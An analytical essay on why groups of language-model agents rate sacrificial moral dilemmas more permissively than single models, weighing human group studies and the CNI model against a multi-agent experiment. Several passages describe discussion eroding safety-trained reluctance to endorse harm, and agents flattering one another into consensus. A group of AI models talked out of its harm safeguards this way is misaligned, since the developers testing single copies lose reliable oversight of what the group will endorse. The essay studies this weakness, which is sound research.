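The model describes a judgment as a series of steps. With probability *C*, the outcome settles the matter. If it does not, the norm settles it with probability *N*. If neither does, the person refuses to act with probability *I* and otherwise acts. The order is a device for the calculation and need not match anyone's train of thought. The chance of getting past both the outcome and the norm and then choosing to act is:

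r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Adding up the routes that lead to approval of the act gives one formula for each version.

| Version | Example | Chance of endorsing action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better outcome, norm requires action | Stop torture over a painting | C + (1 − C)N + r |
| Better outcome, action breaks norm | Torture to find a bomb | C + r |
| Worse outcome, action breaks norm | Torture to find a painting | r |
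| Worse outcome, norm requires action | Stop torture that would find a bomb | (1 − C)N + r |

Suppose that for individuals *C* is 0.3 and both *N* and *I* are 0.5. Then *r* is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.175, and the chance that an individual endorses torture to find the bomb is 0.3 + 0.175, or 0.475. The next table compares these individuals with three imaginary groups that each differ from them in one number.

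| Version | Individuals | C rises to 0.45 | N falls to 0.3 | I falls to 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better outcome, norm requires action | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.755 | 0.930 |
| Better outcome, action breaks norm | 0.475 | 0.588 | 0.545 | 0.580 |
| Worse outcome, action breaks norm | 0.175 | 0.138 | 0.245 | 0.280 |
| Worse outcome, norm requires action | 0.525 | 0.413 | 0.455 | 0.630 |

In the second row, approval rises in all three groups. A researcher who used only sacrificial dilemmas would classify all three as more utilitarian and could not tell which change had occurred.

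The three changes have different effects in the other rows. A group that cares more about outcomes becomes less willing to torture someone over a painting, while a group with weaker norms or less reluctance to act becomes more willing. Weaker norms also make a group less likely to stop torture over a painting, while less reluctance to act makes it more likely to. These directions are the same for any three starting values strictly between 0 and 1.

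Researchers can also calculate *C* from people's answers. Subtracting the last row from the first gives *C* (0.825 − 0.525 = 0.3), because the norm is the same in both rows and only the outcome changes. Subtracting the third row from the second also gives *C*, so comparing the two differences tests the model. If they differ in real data by more than chance would explain, the formulas do not describe how people answered.

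In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) used the CNI model to compare the verdicts of human groups and individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but did not differ from them in sensitivity to norms or in general aversion to action.

This result supports a utilitarian shift but fits poorly with the stress explanation. If being in a group eased the distress of breaking a rule, groups should follow norms less closely or be less reluctant to act, but Rokosz and colleagues found neither. According to the formulas, higher sensitivity to consequences also makes groups stricter about harmful acts with bad outcomes. Such a group would be more likely than an individual to approve of torture to find a bomb, but also more likely to condemn it when only a painting was at stake.

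Failing to find a difference in norms does not prove that groups and individuals weigh norms equally. The CNI model is also controversial. It assumes that a person's *C*, *N* and *I* stay the same across all four versions of a dilemma, and later experiments found evidence against this for *C* and *N*. In the torture example, the assumption might fail because stopping a colleague involves loyalty and a possible confrontation, so a change in the answer may reflect more than the change of norm.

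Thinking harder on one's own does not seem to have the same effect as talking in a group. According to *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to norms, but their sensitivity to consequences did not change. Under the CNI formulas, that would make them less willing to sacrifice anyone. If both results hold, the group effect does not come from extra reflection alone.

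### Groups that moved away from sacrifice

In China, adults became much less willing to push the man off the footbridge when they decided in groups. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 84 adolescents aged 12 to 16 and 99 adults aged 18 to 26. Each participant joined a video meeting with two peers of the same age and gender. They first decided privately whether they would pull the switch and whether they would push the man, then discussed each case until all three agreed.

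Majority voting alone can make groups of three decide differently from individuals. If 24% of adults would push the man and each group follows its majority, only about 15% of randomly formed groups would push him, because a lone supporter is outvoted. The last column of the table gives this expected share for each case, calculated from the private choices.

| Participants | Dilemma | Acted alone | Acted in groups | Expected from majority votes |
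| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adolescents | Switch | 77.4% | 84.6% | 87% |
| Adults | Switch | 45.5% | 35.5% | 43% |
| Adolescents | Footbridge | 54.8% | 60.7% | 57% |
| Adults | Footbridge | 24.2% | 3.0% | 15% |

Majority voting comes close to the adolescents' results in both dilemmas. It also roughly fits the adults' answers to the switch dilemma, where the gap between 35.5% and 43% is two or three groups out of 31. Jiang and colleagues argue that adults did not change their minds by following the majority, but in the switch dilemma they could have.

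The adults' answers to the footbridge dilemma do need an explanation beyond majority voting. Only one of the 33 groups chose to push the man, while majority voting would produce about five. Under majority voting, the chance of seeing one or none is about 3%. Friends also tend to think alike, so fewer supporters of pushing would be outvoted, which makes the drop even harder to explain by votes alone.

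Refusing to push is usually called the deontological verdict, but the adult groups that refused mostly gave other kinds of reasons, which suggests that many adults were not following a rule against killing. These groups blamed the five people for being on the track in 35% of their answers and mentioned legal trouble for whoever acted in 22%. They appealed to a moral principle, such as not deciding over another person's life, in only 4%, and to an equal right to life in 9%.

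Worry about responsibility also appeared in Japan. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 female students three times whether one should pull the switch. The students answered first within five seconds, then without a time limit, and finally after talking for about five minutes in groups of three or four that did not have to agree. The share in favor of pulling it fell from 52.9% to 43.7% to 37.0%.

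Students who did not want to be responsible for a death were less likely to favor pulling the switch, while agreement with statements about rights and dignity mostly did not predict their answers. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore doubt that "deontological" is the right name for a refusal to act. However, their scales for responsibility and for rights and dignity overlap. Someone who follows a rule against killing could also agree with one of the responsibility statements, that they could not sacrifice a person on the basis of a personal decision.

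The effect of discussion is uncertain here too, because every student answered in the same order and none answered a third time without a discussion. Support had already fallen before the discussion, so some of the later fall may have continued that trend.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the conflict with the Munich experiments comes from a difference in what participants were asked. Keshmirian's participants judged a decision that someone else had already made, whereas the Chinese participants decided what they would do themselves. People deciding for themselves may think more about blame and regret. The Japanese study fits this idea because its scenario placed the students next to the lever.

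But the two Asian experiments also differ from the German ones in culture and in the dilemmas they used. Both teams cite evidence that people in East Asia are less willing than Westerners to sacrifice one person for several. That could explain low support in private, but doesn't by itself explain why support falls further in a group. An experiment that put both questions to groups in both regions could separate the effect of the question from that of culture.

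The wish to agree with others is unlikely to make groups more utilitarian. Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, found that strangers in a video meeting could change a person's judgments on half of the dilemmas tested. In online experiments by Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, in *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, people saw others' ratings and could revise their own. Among the 346 participants in the main test, those who leaned toward utilitarian verdicts were more likely to conform than those who leaned toward deontological ones. In an evenly divided group, that difference would pull the shared verdict toward the deontological side, so a utilitarian shift would have to overcome that pull.

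### Whether groups accept everything more easily

A rise in acceptability could also mean that groups become more lenient about every option. In a 2025 conference talk, *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar described two preregistered studies that tested this. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups and alone again. Unlike the Munich participants, they rated both the utilitarian and the deontological option, judging how acceptable each was and how far morality required it.

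Germar compared two predictions. If groups become more utilitarian, they should favor the utilitarian option more and the deontological option less. If members settle on what they can all accept, both options should seem more acceptable and less strongly required. The results supported the second prediction, not the first. Groups also moved toward their majority's opinion, and the discussion changed members' later private judgments, which contradicts the first Munich experiment.

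If people rate only the utilitarian option, this kind of leniency looks like a utilitarian shift. The Munich participants rated only the decision in the story, which was always the utilitarian one, so those experiments can't rule out leniency.

The results of Rokosz and colleagues count against general leniency. A group that found every act more acceptable would show less aversion to action in the CNI model, but the researchers found no such difference. The language models' ratings do not fit general leniency well either, because discussion raised approval of personal harm but left approval of impersonal harm almost unchanged. Still, neither result replaces a direct test in which the same groups rate both options before and after they talk.

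## Three explanations and what each predicts

Models in a group could reach higher ratings through a different process than people do. Discussion might lead them to give more weight to outcomes or less weight to the rule against harming someone. The format of the conversation might also change the ratings without giving the models better reasons.

Keshmirian and colleagues print one conversation in full, and it could support any of these explanations. The agents discuss a wartime dilemma in which an enemy doctor who performs lethal experiments tells a parent to bring him one of two children, or he will take both. The first agent rated choosing a child at 2 out of 7. Over six rounds, each new rating matched the previous one or was a point higher, until both agents gave a 6. In private, one of them then raised its rating to 7.

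The agents discussed the child who would survive, which is an outcome. They kept returning to the parent's lack of free choice, which is an excuse for breaking a rule. They also praised each other in every message after the first and repeated whole sentences from earlier messages, which is a feature of the discussion's form. A single conversation chosen as an illustration can't decide between the three explanations.

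### Outcomes count for more

Discussion could draw attention to outcomes if agents mention consequences that a model answering alone leaves out, or if the extra rounds let a model correct its first reaction against the act.

The idea of correction comes from Joshua Greene, whose dilemmas the experiment used. According to his *dual-process theory*, a quick negative emotion supports the verdict that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, while deliberately weighing harms and benefits supports the verdict that it is acceptable. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and colleagues had people search for digits while judging dilemmas, which slowed their utilitarian decisions.

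Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, encouraged people to reflect by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who took the test before judging the dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers, as did those who reflected more on the test.

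Applied to models, the theory would explain why ratings rose only on personal dilemmas. If a model's first answer contains something like a quick reaction against hands-on harm, the model has many chances to correct it over six rounds of discussion. Impersonal dilemmas provoke less of that reaction, so there is less to correct. One weakness is that the solo model also reasoned before giving its rating.

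Two papers challenge the theory itself. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, ran four studies in which people answered a dilemma at the start and again after more thought. People who ended with the utilitarian verdict had often given it the first time, so they had nothing to correct. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found that problems with no tempting wrong answer could predict utilitarian verdicts as well as the original test did. It is therefore doubtful that the test predicts these verdicts because it measures whether people correct their first impressions.

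Other researchers have struggled to replicate the effects of both distraction and encouraged reflection. *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (2015) calls the evidence on reflective people inconsistent and hard to interpret because of flaws in the studies. Kara-Yakoubian's result even points the other way, since thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a commentary by a supporter of the theory, accepts that the theory needs revision and suggests dropping the idea that one response starts before the other.

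Discussion could make agents give outcomes more weight whether or not their first answers were hasty, so the outcome explanation doesn't depend on the theory of fast and slow thinking. The finding that human groups are more sensitive to consequences than individuals supports this explanation better than any of the work on that theory does.

### Whether models notice what matters

A different objection is that models may be bad at noticing the considerations a good discussion should bring out. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, 2026) tested six models on five moral skills: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying why they mattered, reaching a conclusion and naming any missing information. Nearly 600 members of the public then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one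 for each skill.

On 12 cases from earlier research, every model did at least as well as lay people on all five skills. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new cases, hiding the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoiding morally loaded words. On these, three of the six models were significantly worse than lay people at picking out the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest deficit, at −0.35 on a log-odds scale, so its answer would beat a lay person's in about 41% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal performance.

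If models often miss what matters, longer discussions could add more considerations without adding the right ones. Copies of one model would also tend to miss the same things.

Defenders of the outcome explanation can reasonably reply that Greene's dilemmas state the relevant features openly, so agents don't need to search for them. In the new cases, no model differed significantly from lay people at giving reasons for the features it had found or at drawing conclusions from them. Llama 3.3, the only one also used in the group experiment, was no worse than lay people at finding the features. The comparison also somewhat favored the humans, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer.

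But this reply makes it harder to claim that agents bring up consequences that a single model overlooks. If a short dilemma already states who will live and die, a second agent has little to point out. Kilov and colleagues originally collected five answers per model for each case but kept only one because the five were so similar. The wartime conversation also counts against the claim, because the first agent observed in its first message that choosing one child might save the other and still gave a rating of 2.

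Agents can raise different points when given different roles. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which models with assigned personas debate a policy as an ethics panel. Swapping two personas changed the arguments and alliances, even when the panel's final choice stayed the same. In the experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues, the agents had no such roles, and each agent's standing instruction contained only a name. The outcome explanation is therefore more plausible as a claim about how much weight agents give to known consequences than about whether they find new ones.

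Keshmirian and colleagues have argued both for and against this explanation. In the July version, they pooled answers from all six models to a CNI questionnaire and concluded that groups of models, like human groups, become more sensitive to outcomes. But the abstracts of both that version and the final one attribute only the human shift to sensitivity to outcomes. Both abstracts also mention greater impartiality in models, which is closer to the outcome explanation than to the loss of a rule, because an agent that gives strangers full weight has more reason to save five of them.

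### Rules against harm weaken

Developers train chatbots not to endorse harm, and this training probably contributes to their low solo ratings on personal dilemmas. Keshmirian and colleagues expected safety measures to make the models especially sensitive to direct, active harm. If discussion weakens the models' reluctance to endorse harm, ratings should rise mainly where that reluctance is strongest, which fits the rise on personal dilemmas alone.

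Late in a discussion, much of the transcript that an agent receives may be about why this particular act is forgivable, for example because nobody had a better option, the person who acted meant well, or the threat came from someone else. These excuses don't change how many people live or die, but each makes breaking the rule seem less serious. In the wartime conversation, the second agent called the parent's choice "a tragic necessity rather than a morally reprehensible act" and raised the rating to 3.

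That example isn't clear evidence for excuses either. The first agent had already mentioned the parent's duress when it gave its rating of 2, so later messages mostly repeated and expanded on that excuse. Repetition could weaken a trained reluctance, but it is also a feature of the conversation's form.

Groups of people may become more permissive because each person can feel less responsible for a harmful act when several approve of it together. On their conference poster, Keshmirian and colleagues link the lower anxiety in the human experiments to this sharing of responsibility.

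Models could show a similar pattern without feeling anything. In the human writing they learned from, people who decide together may use more forgiving language than people who decide alone, and a model could reproduce that difference. The models' outputs are not evidence that they felt stress or relief. The fall in disgust that Keshmirian and colleagues measured with an automatic classifier is a change in wording. "Relief" also describes the wording poorly, because the share of arguments classified as fearful rose from 20% to 24%.

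Keshmirian and colleagues, who ran the study, favor this explanation for some of the models. In July, they described Qwen3 groups as generally more willing to break norms and GPT-4.1 groups as willing to do so when the benefit was large. On the poster, they still say that some models become less sensitive to norms, but they now call GPT-4.1 impartial and Qwen3 focused on action.

A leaning toward action is not the same as a weaker rule against harm, although standard sacrificial dilemmas can't separate the two.

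### The form of the conversation moves the ratings

Agents might also raise their ratings without giving more weight to outcomes or less to rules. The prompt asks them to reach a consensus, so an agent that sees a different rating has a reason to move toward it. Chatbots also tend to be agreeable, and an agent that praises another's argument is less likely to keep its own rating unchanged. Finally, language models continue patterns in their input, so if the ratings in a transcript run 2, 3, 4, the natural next rating is 5.

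Some of this influence could start before the models exchange arguments. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses 1,000 everyday conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each conflict three times alone, and also in the first round of a debate where both sides answered at the same time. Any difference in that round comes from the debate instructions, since no model has yet read an opponent's answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude each gave a similar distribution of verdicts in both settings, while Gemini's changed more.

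GPT-4.1 also shifted least in the group experiment, which fits the idea that the setting affects some models more than others. But one model in two experiments is weak evidence, and the verdicts in the forum cases assign blame rather than approve or reject a sacrifice.

*One Axis No Brake* reports that when most agents start with the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, debate turns their shared mistake into a confident consensus. Adding agents, mixing models or including a stronger one did not fix this, but giving the agents new information before they revised their answers helped.

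This result seems to count against the form explanation. When the six models answered personal dilemmas on their own, all of them disapproved on average. If discussion simply amplified a shared starting opinion, their ratings should have fallen, but they rose. The form explanation has to account for that rise.

The shift may occur because agreeable agents tend to add qualifications. A rating of 2 can fall by only one point but rise by five, so an agent that replies to a firm condemnation by calling the case complex will more often raise the rating than lower it. This would push ratings toward the middle of the scale. It would also explain why ratings didn't change on impersonal dilemmas, if the solo ratings there were already near 4. It doesn't explain the wartime conversation, in which the ratings passed 4 and kept rising. That would need another explanation, such as agents continuing a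 rising pattern.

Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from work on other tasks. Keshmirian and colleagues do not adopt it, but they say it is unclear which words in the prompts or replies produce the shift, and on their poster they recommend built-in dissent to prevent a "runaway consensus". *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites the shift as something that groups of models do and single models don't, which is compatible with any of the three explanations.

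### What would tell them apart

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own. In *self-debate*, one model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer. *Mixed groups* contain different models.

| Test | Outcomes count for more | Rules against harm weaken | Form moves the ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct and indirect harm | Both rise, direct harm more if reflection corrects a first reaction | Direct harm rises most | The type with the lower solo ratings rises most |
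| Harm that brings no benefit | Approval falls | Approval rises | Approval rises from a low start |
| Self-debate | Ratings rise about as much as in a group | Ratings rise if the model supplies its own excuses, but not if sharing responsibility matters | Ratings rise less, because there is no one to agree with |
| Mixed groups | Larger rise, if different models stress different consequences | Smaller rise, if one member holds to the rule | Members converge, in a direction that depends on where they start |
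| Reworded questions | Shift toward the better outcome survives | Shift survives if the act still breaks a rule | Shift changes with the scale or the request for consensus |
| Private ratings | Stay high | Stay high if excuses persuaded the agent, fall if shared responsibility mattered | Stay high while the transcript remains in the prompt |

Cases of harm without benefit are an especially useful test, because the outcome explanation predicts that approval will fall while the other two predict that it will rise. The CNI example of torture over a stolen painting is one such case. The test could still miss a weaker rule against harm, because if the agents excuse harm only for the greater good, they have no excuse here and their approval might not change.

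Self-debate keeps the extra reflection but removes the other agents. If self-debate produced the whole shift, shared responsibility could not be the cause. Some effects of the discussion's format would remain possible, because a self-debate can also produce a long transcript with a series of ratings.

Reversing the scale, so that 7 meant completely unacceptable, could help show whether agents are responding to reasons or continuing a pattern in the numbers. Agents moved by outcomes or excuses would give lower numbers, while agents continuing a rising pattern would give higher numbers and appear to approve of the sacrifice less. Agents drifting toward the middle would become more approving on either scale, so removing the request for consensus might be a more informative test for them.

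Private ratings are the least useful test in Keshmirian and colleagues' design, because all three explanations are consistent with ratings staying high while the transcript is in the prompt. It would be better to collect the final rating after removing the transcript or replacing it with a neutral list of the arguments.

The explanations can be true together. Excuses might cause most of the shift in one model and agreeable replies most of it in another, or two causes might have opposite effects that cancel out. A result that contradicts an explanation's prediction therefore shows that the explanation is incomplete for that model, but doesn't rule out that its mechanism contributes.

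### Whether the shift is an error

Philosophers disagree about the right verdict in these dilemmas, so a shift toward utilitarian verdicts is not in itself a mistake. A utilitarian could say that a solo model's rating for pushing the man off the footbridge is too low and the group's is closer to the truth, while a deontologist could say that the solo model was right to condemn the act and the discussion made its judgment worse. If there is one correct rating, a model that gives two different ratings must be wrong at least once, but we can't tell when from the shift alone.

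If discussion leads models to give outcomes more weight, the shift could be an improvement, for example if they had previously underrated the lives of the five. Greene has argued that utilitarian verdicts are more reliable because they are linked to reasoning, but many philosophers reject this inference. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) criticises the assumption that deliberate thinking, or System 2, is correct by definition. Models can still give outcomes too much weight after six rounds of careful argument.

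If group discussion weakens a model's rule against direct harm, even a utilitarian has reason to worry. A utilitarian might welcome the new verdict on the footbridge dilemma, but a model that accepts excuses for breaking its rule may also approve of harm that helps nobody. A developer who trained the model not to endorse direct harm would have a safeguard that works when the model is tested alone but partly fails in a group.

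If models change their ratings because of the form of the discussion, such as its politeness or the numbers already given, they are making a mistake on any moral view. Those features are not facts about the dilemma, so any improvement in the ratings would be luck.

Keshmirian and colleagues worry mainly about medicine and law, where researchers already use groups of models to simulate hospitals and work through legal problems. They imagine medical agents that become willing to sacrifice one patient for the greater good, violating a physician's duty to do no harm, and warn that the resulting loss of trust could be catastrophic. A utilitarian could share this worry, since patients who feared being sacrificed might avoid hospitals, and more people would die as a result. The experiment doesn't show that medical agents would act this way, because the models only rated stories.

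Keshmirian and colleagues find some causes of the shift easier to defend than others. Legal systems are meant to be impartial, whereas a general willingness to break norms would be a risk in them. But they note that impartiality can cause problems too. People generally think that self-driving cars should minimise deaths, yet they are much less willing to buy one that doesn't put its passengers first.

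Their argument for testing groups holds whichever verdict is right. A hospital that tested only one copy of a model would not know how several copies would judge a case together. Even if the group's judgment were better, the hospital would have approved the system based on different answers.

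## Which part of the models' moral judgment changes

Because sacrificial dilemmas alone can't separate the possible causes of the shift, Keshmirian and colleagues gave the six models three more questionnaires: the CNI scenarios, the Oxford scale and a set of historical dilemmas. They also used software to check whether the wording of the arguments changed along with the ratings. Almost all the numbers come from their July version. On the conference poster, they describe how each model's judgment changed but give no table of the figures.

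### Acts that are both best and required

On the CNI scenarios, Keshmirian and colleagues pooled the six models and compared group ratings with solo ratings in each of the four versions. Group ratings were significantly higher in only one version, where acting leads to the better outcome and the norm also requires acting (estimate 0.328, p = 0.045). In the torture example, this is the version where an officer stops a colleague from torturing a suspect over a stolen painting.

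A utilitarian and a deontologist would both want the officer to step in, so stronger approval here isn't a move from one view to the other. There was no significant change in the version about torture to find a bomb, which resembles the footbridge dilemma. The CNI scenarios therefore did not clearly reproduce the shift that the team wanted to explain, perhaps because the acts in these scenarios are less direct than those in Greene's personal dilemmas.

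The team still concluded that discussion makes models more sensitive to consequences when an act is morally permissible, without changing their sensitivity to norms or their preference for inaction. But they report no estimates of *C*, *N* or *I*. They compared ratings between conditions and based their conclusion about all three on the one significant result. On the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues explain that the CNI model can estimate these numbers, but they list none there either.

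### What the one rise could mean

The formula for the version where ratings rose simplifies to:

C + (1 − C)N + r = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I

A person rejects such an act only if neither the outcome nor the norm settles the matter and the person then refuses to act. Raising *C*, raising *N* or lowering *I* each makes rejection less likely, so the rise in approval is consistent with any of these changes. A lower *N* would reduce approval, so the pooled result counts against weaker norms as the only change, although the July abstract names them as one of the two mechanisms.

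No change in the three numbers can raise approval only in this version, because the two ways of calculating *C* would then give different results. So either approval in the other versions also changed, but not by statistically significant amounts, or the CNI model doesn't describe how the language models answer.

Fairly large changes could have missed significance. The estimate of 0.328 has a z-value of 3.07, which normally gives a p-value of about 0.002. The reported p-value of 0.045 matches a correction for comparing every pair among eight averages (four versions in two conditions). Under that correction, an estimate must be about 3.03 standard errors from zero to be significant. The standard error here is about 0.107, so if the other versions had similar standard errors, a rise of 0.32 would not have been significant.

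The table shows how much the log odds of endorsing the act should have changed in the other versions. The calculation starts with the same imaginary individuals as the earlier example (*C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5, *I* = 0.5) and changes one parameter by just enough to produce the reported rise. The CNI model deals with yes/no answers, so the comparison treats a high rating as an endorsement.

| Version | C rises to 0.47 | N rises to 0.62 | I falls to 0.38 |
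| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better outcome, norm requires action | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Better outcome, action breaks norm | +0.52 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Worse outcome, action breaks norm | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.27 |
| Worse outcome, norm requires action | −0.52 | +0.17 | +0.17 |

An increase in sensitivity to consequences (*C*), which the team inferred, fits the results worst. It should have moved two other versions by 0.52, which the team would probably have detected. This result does not depend much on the starting values. When acting has the better outcome, a small increase in *C* raises the log odds of endorsing the act by 1/(P(1 − C)) times that increase, where *P* is the chance of endorsing it. The effect is larger when *P* is lower, and people endorse an act less often when it breaks a norm. So if only *C* had risen, approval of torture to find a bomb should have risen more than approval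 of stopping torture over a painting.

A weaker preference for inaction fits this example best. It raises the probability of endorsing the act by the same amount in all four versions, but the same increase is a larger change in log-odds when the probability is already close to 0 or 1. The version with the highest approval can therefore be the only one with a statistically significant change. General leniency, in which groups rate everything as more acceptable, would produce much the same pattern.

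This reading is tentative. A general readiness to act should also raise ratings on impersonal dilemmas, but those ratings did not change. The pooled figures may also combine models that moved in different directions. If the ratings within a conversation are almost identical, the standard error could be too small by a factor of up to 1.73. At that limit, even the one significant rise would be only about 1.8 standard errors.

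### How the descriptions of the models changed

Keshmirian and colleagues argued in July that the pooled result hid distinct styles of reasoning, and they described four of the models. Their poster describes all six, and several of its descriptions differ from the July ones.

| Model | Groups in the July version | Groups on the poster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Override a rule when the gain is high | "Impartial utilitarian": more focused on outcomes and beneficence |
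| Llama 3.3 | Maximise good outcomes, with little regard for norms or for acting versus not acting | Prefer the greatest overall good, even when this breaks norms |
| QwQ | Maximise good outcomes, whether by acting or by not acting | Endorse acting when it brings the most benefit |
| Qwen3 | Are generally willing to break norms | Endorse acting when it brings the most benefit |
| Gemma 3 | Not described | Are utilitarian only when the act stays within moral norms |
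| Qwen2.5 | Not described | Change little outside personal dilemmas |

The two descriptions of GPT-4.1 are compatible, since someone who gives everyone's welfare equal weight may break a rule when enough people benefit. But overriding a rule suggests that the shift comes from giving the rule less weight, while impartiality suggests that it comes from giving the people at risk more weight. The July description was based on a rise in approval of norm-breaking acts with better outcomes (0.427, p = 0.049). That rise alone could reflect a higher *C*, a lower *N* or a lower *I*, so it doesn't favor either description.

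QwQ's description changed more. In July, its groups reportedly showed no preference for whether the best outcome came from acting or from doing nothing, but on the poster they favor acting. The July evidence for QwQ is also confusing, because the team describes a utilitarian boost on acts that are both best and required, but the estimate is negative (−0.363, p = 0.040). For GPT-4.1, a positive estimate means groups gave higher ratings. Unless the team subtracted in opposite directions for the two models, either the sign or the description is wrong.

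This description of Gemma is hard to reconcile with the main experiment. A group that is utilitarian only within moral norms should not become more willing to kill one person to save several. Yet Gemma had the largest shift of the six models on those dilemmas, at 1.65. Perhaps Gemma's groups stayed within norms on the CNI scenarios but not on Greene's dilemmas. In that case, the CNI scenarios are a poor guide to what changed in Gemma's answers to Greene's dilemmas.

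The labels are therefore best read as summaries of which comparisons reached significance on a particular questionnaire. Some of the variety in labels could be due to chance. Six models and four versions give 24 comparisons, and about one would fall below 0.05 by chance if the team didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The p-values for GPT-4.1 and QwQ are both just under 0.05. Llama 3.3's result (p < 0.0001) is much harder to attribute to chance.

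### Llama 3.3 and worse outcomes

In July, Keshmirian and colleagues called Llama 3.3 the "Outcome Optimizer" because its groups showed the largest utilitarian shift on the CNI scenarios. They were surprised that its groups also became more favorable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes. Someone who cares more about outcomes should become less favorable to such decisions. If the observation is correct, more weight on outcomes can't fully explain Llama 3.3's shift, and general leniency becomes a more plausible explanation.

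However, the team's labels contradict this observation. The team reports that approval of the worst outcomes rose in the "Action-Congruent" scenarios, which it had defined as those where acting has the best outcome and respects the norm. If that definition is right, Llama's groups only became more favorable to acts that nearly everyone would support.

The evidence for the large utilitarian shift has a similar problem. The team reports one estimate, −0.868, for two versions together. By their definitions, acting breaks a norm in both versions, but it has the better outcome in one and the worse outcome in the other. The meaning of the estimate depends on its sign and on which decision the model was rating:

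- If the sign is correct and the ratings concern acting, Llama's groups approved less of breaking norms whatever the outcome. Together with higher approval of acts that norms require, this suggests greater sensitivity to norms, the opposite of the team's description.
- If the sign is reversed and the ratings concern acting, the groups approved more of acting in all three versions, including one where acting breaks a norm and makes things worse. This suggests less reluctance to act, or leniency.
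- If the sign is reversed but the ratings concern whichever decision has the better outcome, the groups moved toward better outcomes in all three versions. Only this reading supports the label "Outcome Optimizer", and it requires the remark about worst outcomes to be a mistake.

The prompt does not settle the question, because it asks how acceptable a person's "decision" is, which could mean acting or not acting. On the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues keep the claim that Llama 3.3 maximises the overall good but no longer mention the worst outcomes. They may have corrected a mistake or just left out a detail. A table of Llama's average solo and group ratings for each version would show which.

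### Harm and impartiality on the Oxford scale

The Oxford scale should be easier to interpret because it measures impartial beneficence and instrumental harm separately. As with the dilemmas, the groups were prompted to reach a consensus.

Keshmirian and colleagues reported in July that impartial beneficence rose significantly in groups when data from all six models were pooled (p < 0.0001). Their table of estimates for each model shows the opposite pattern.

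| Model | Impartial beneficence | p | Instrumental harm | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 | 0.46 | 3.35 | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 0.0007 | 1.67 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | < 0.0001 | 1.63 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.68 | −0.43 | 0.24 |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 0.017 | 2.61 | < 0.0001 |

According to the table, impartial beneficence fell in five of the six models, significantly in three, while instrumental harm rose significantly in five. Qwen3 changed little on either measure. Pooling these models should not produce a highly significant rise in impartial beneficence, because the only positive estimate is close to zero. It could do so if the models contributed very different shares of the solo and group ratings, but the team describes the same design for all six.

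If the table is correct, the Oxford scale results support the explanation that rules against harm weaken. Group discussion would increase agreement that harming an innocent person can be right, but would not increase agreement that strangers deserve equal concern. The abstract's claim of "enhanced impartiality" would then be wrong, at least for this scale.

If the table is wrong and the sentence is right, either of two simple mistakes could be the cause. The table may show solo ratings minus group ratings, which would reverse every sign, or its headings for the two scales may be swapped. With either correction, impartial beneficence rises in five models and instrumental harm falls in five. That would favor the outcome explanation, because groups would endorse concern for strangers more strongly and harm as a general principle less strongly.

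Keshmirian and colleagues repeat the sentence's claim in their revised work. In the final abstract, they still give enhanced impartiality as an example of what changes, and on the poster they say that GPT-4.1 groups become more beneficence-oriented. In the July table, however, GPT-4.1 moves significantly in the other direction. Neither the abstract nor the poster text includes Oxford estimates, so neither resolves the conflict.

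The main experiment fits the table better, because it would be strange for models to approve more of killing one person in a story while agreeing less that such harm can be justified. This is possible, since people also accept exceptions in particular cases that they reject as general principles. The two measures don't always shift together. Qwen3 had the second-largest shift on personal dilemmas, at 1.23, but no significant change on instrumental harm. Across the six models, the two sets of estimates are only weakly correlated (about 0.16).

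A drift toward the middle of the rating scale could also produce the pattern in the table. Marraffini and colleagues found that single models usually reject instrumental harm and often agree more with impartial beneficence. If groups moderate their initial opinions, agreement with instrumental harm would rise and agreement with impartial beneficence would fall, without any change in how models weigh rules or outcomes. Testing this requires these six models' average solo ratings for each, which the July version doesn't list.

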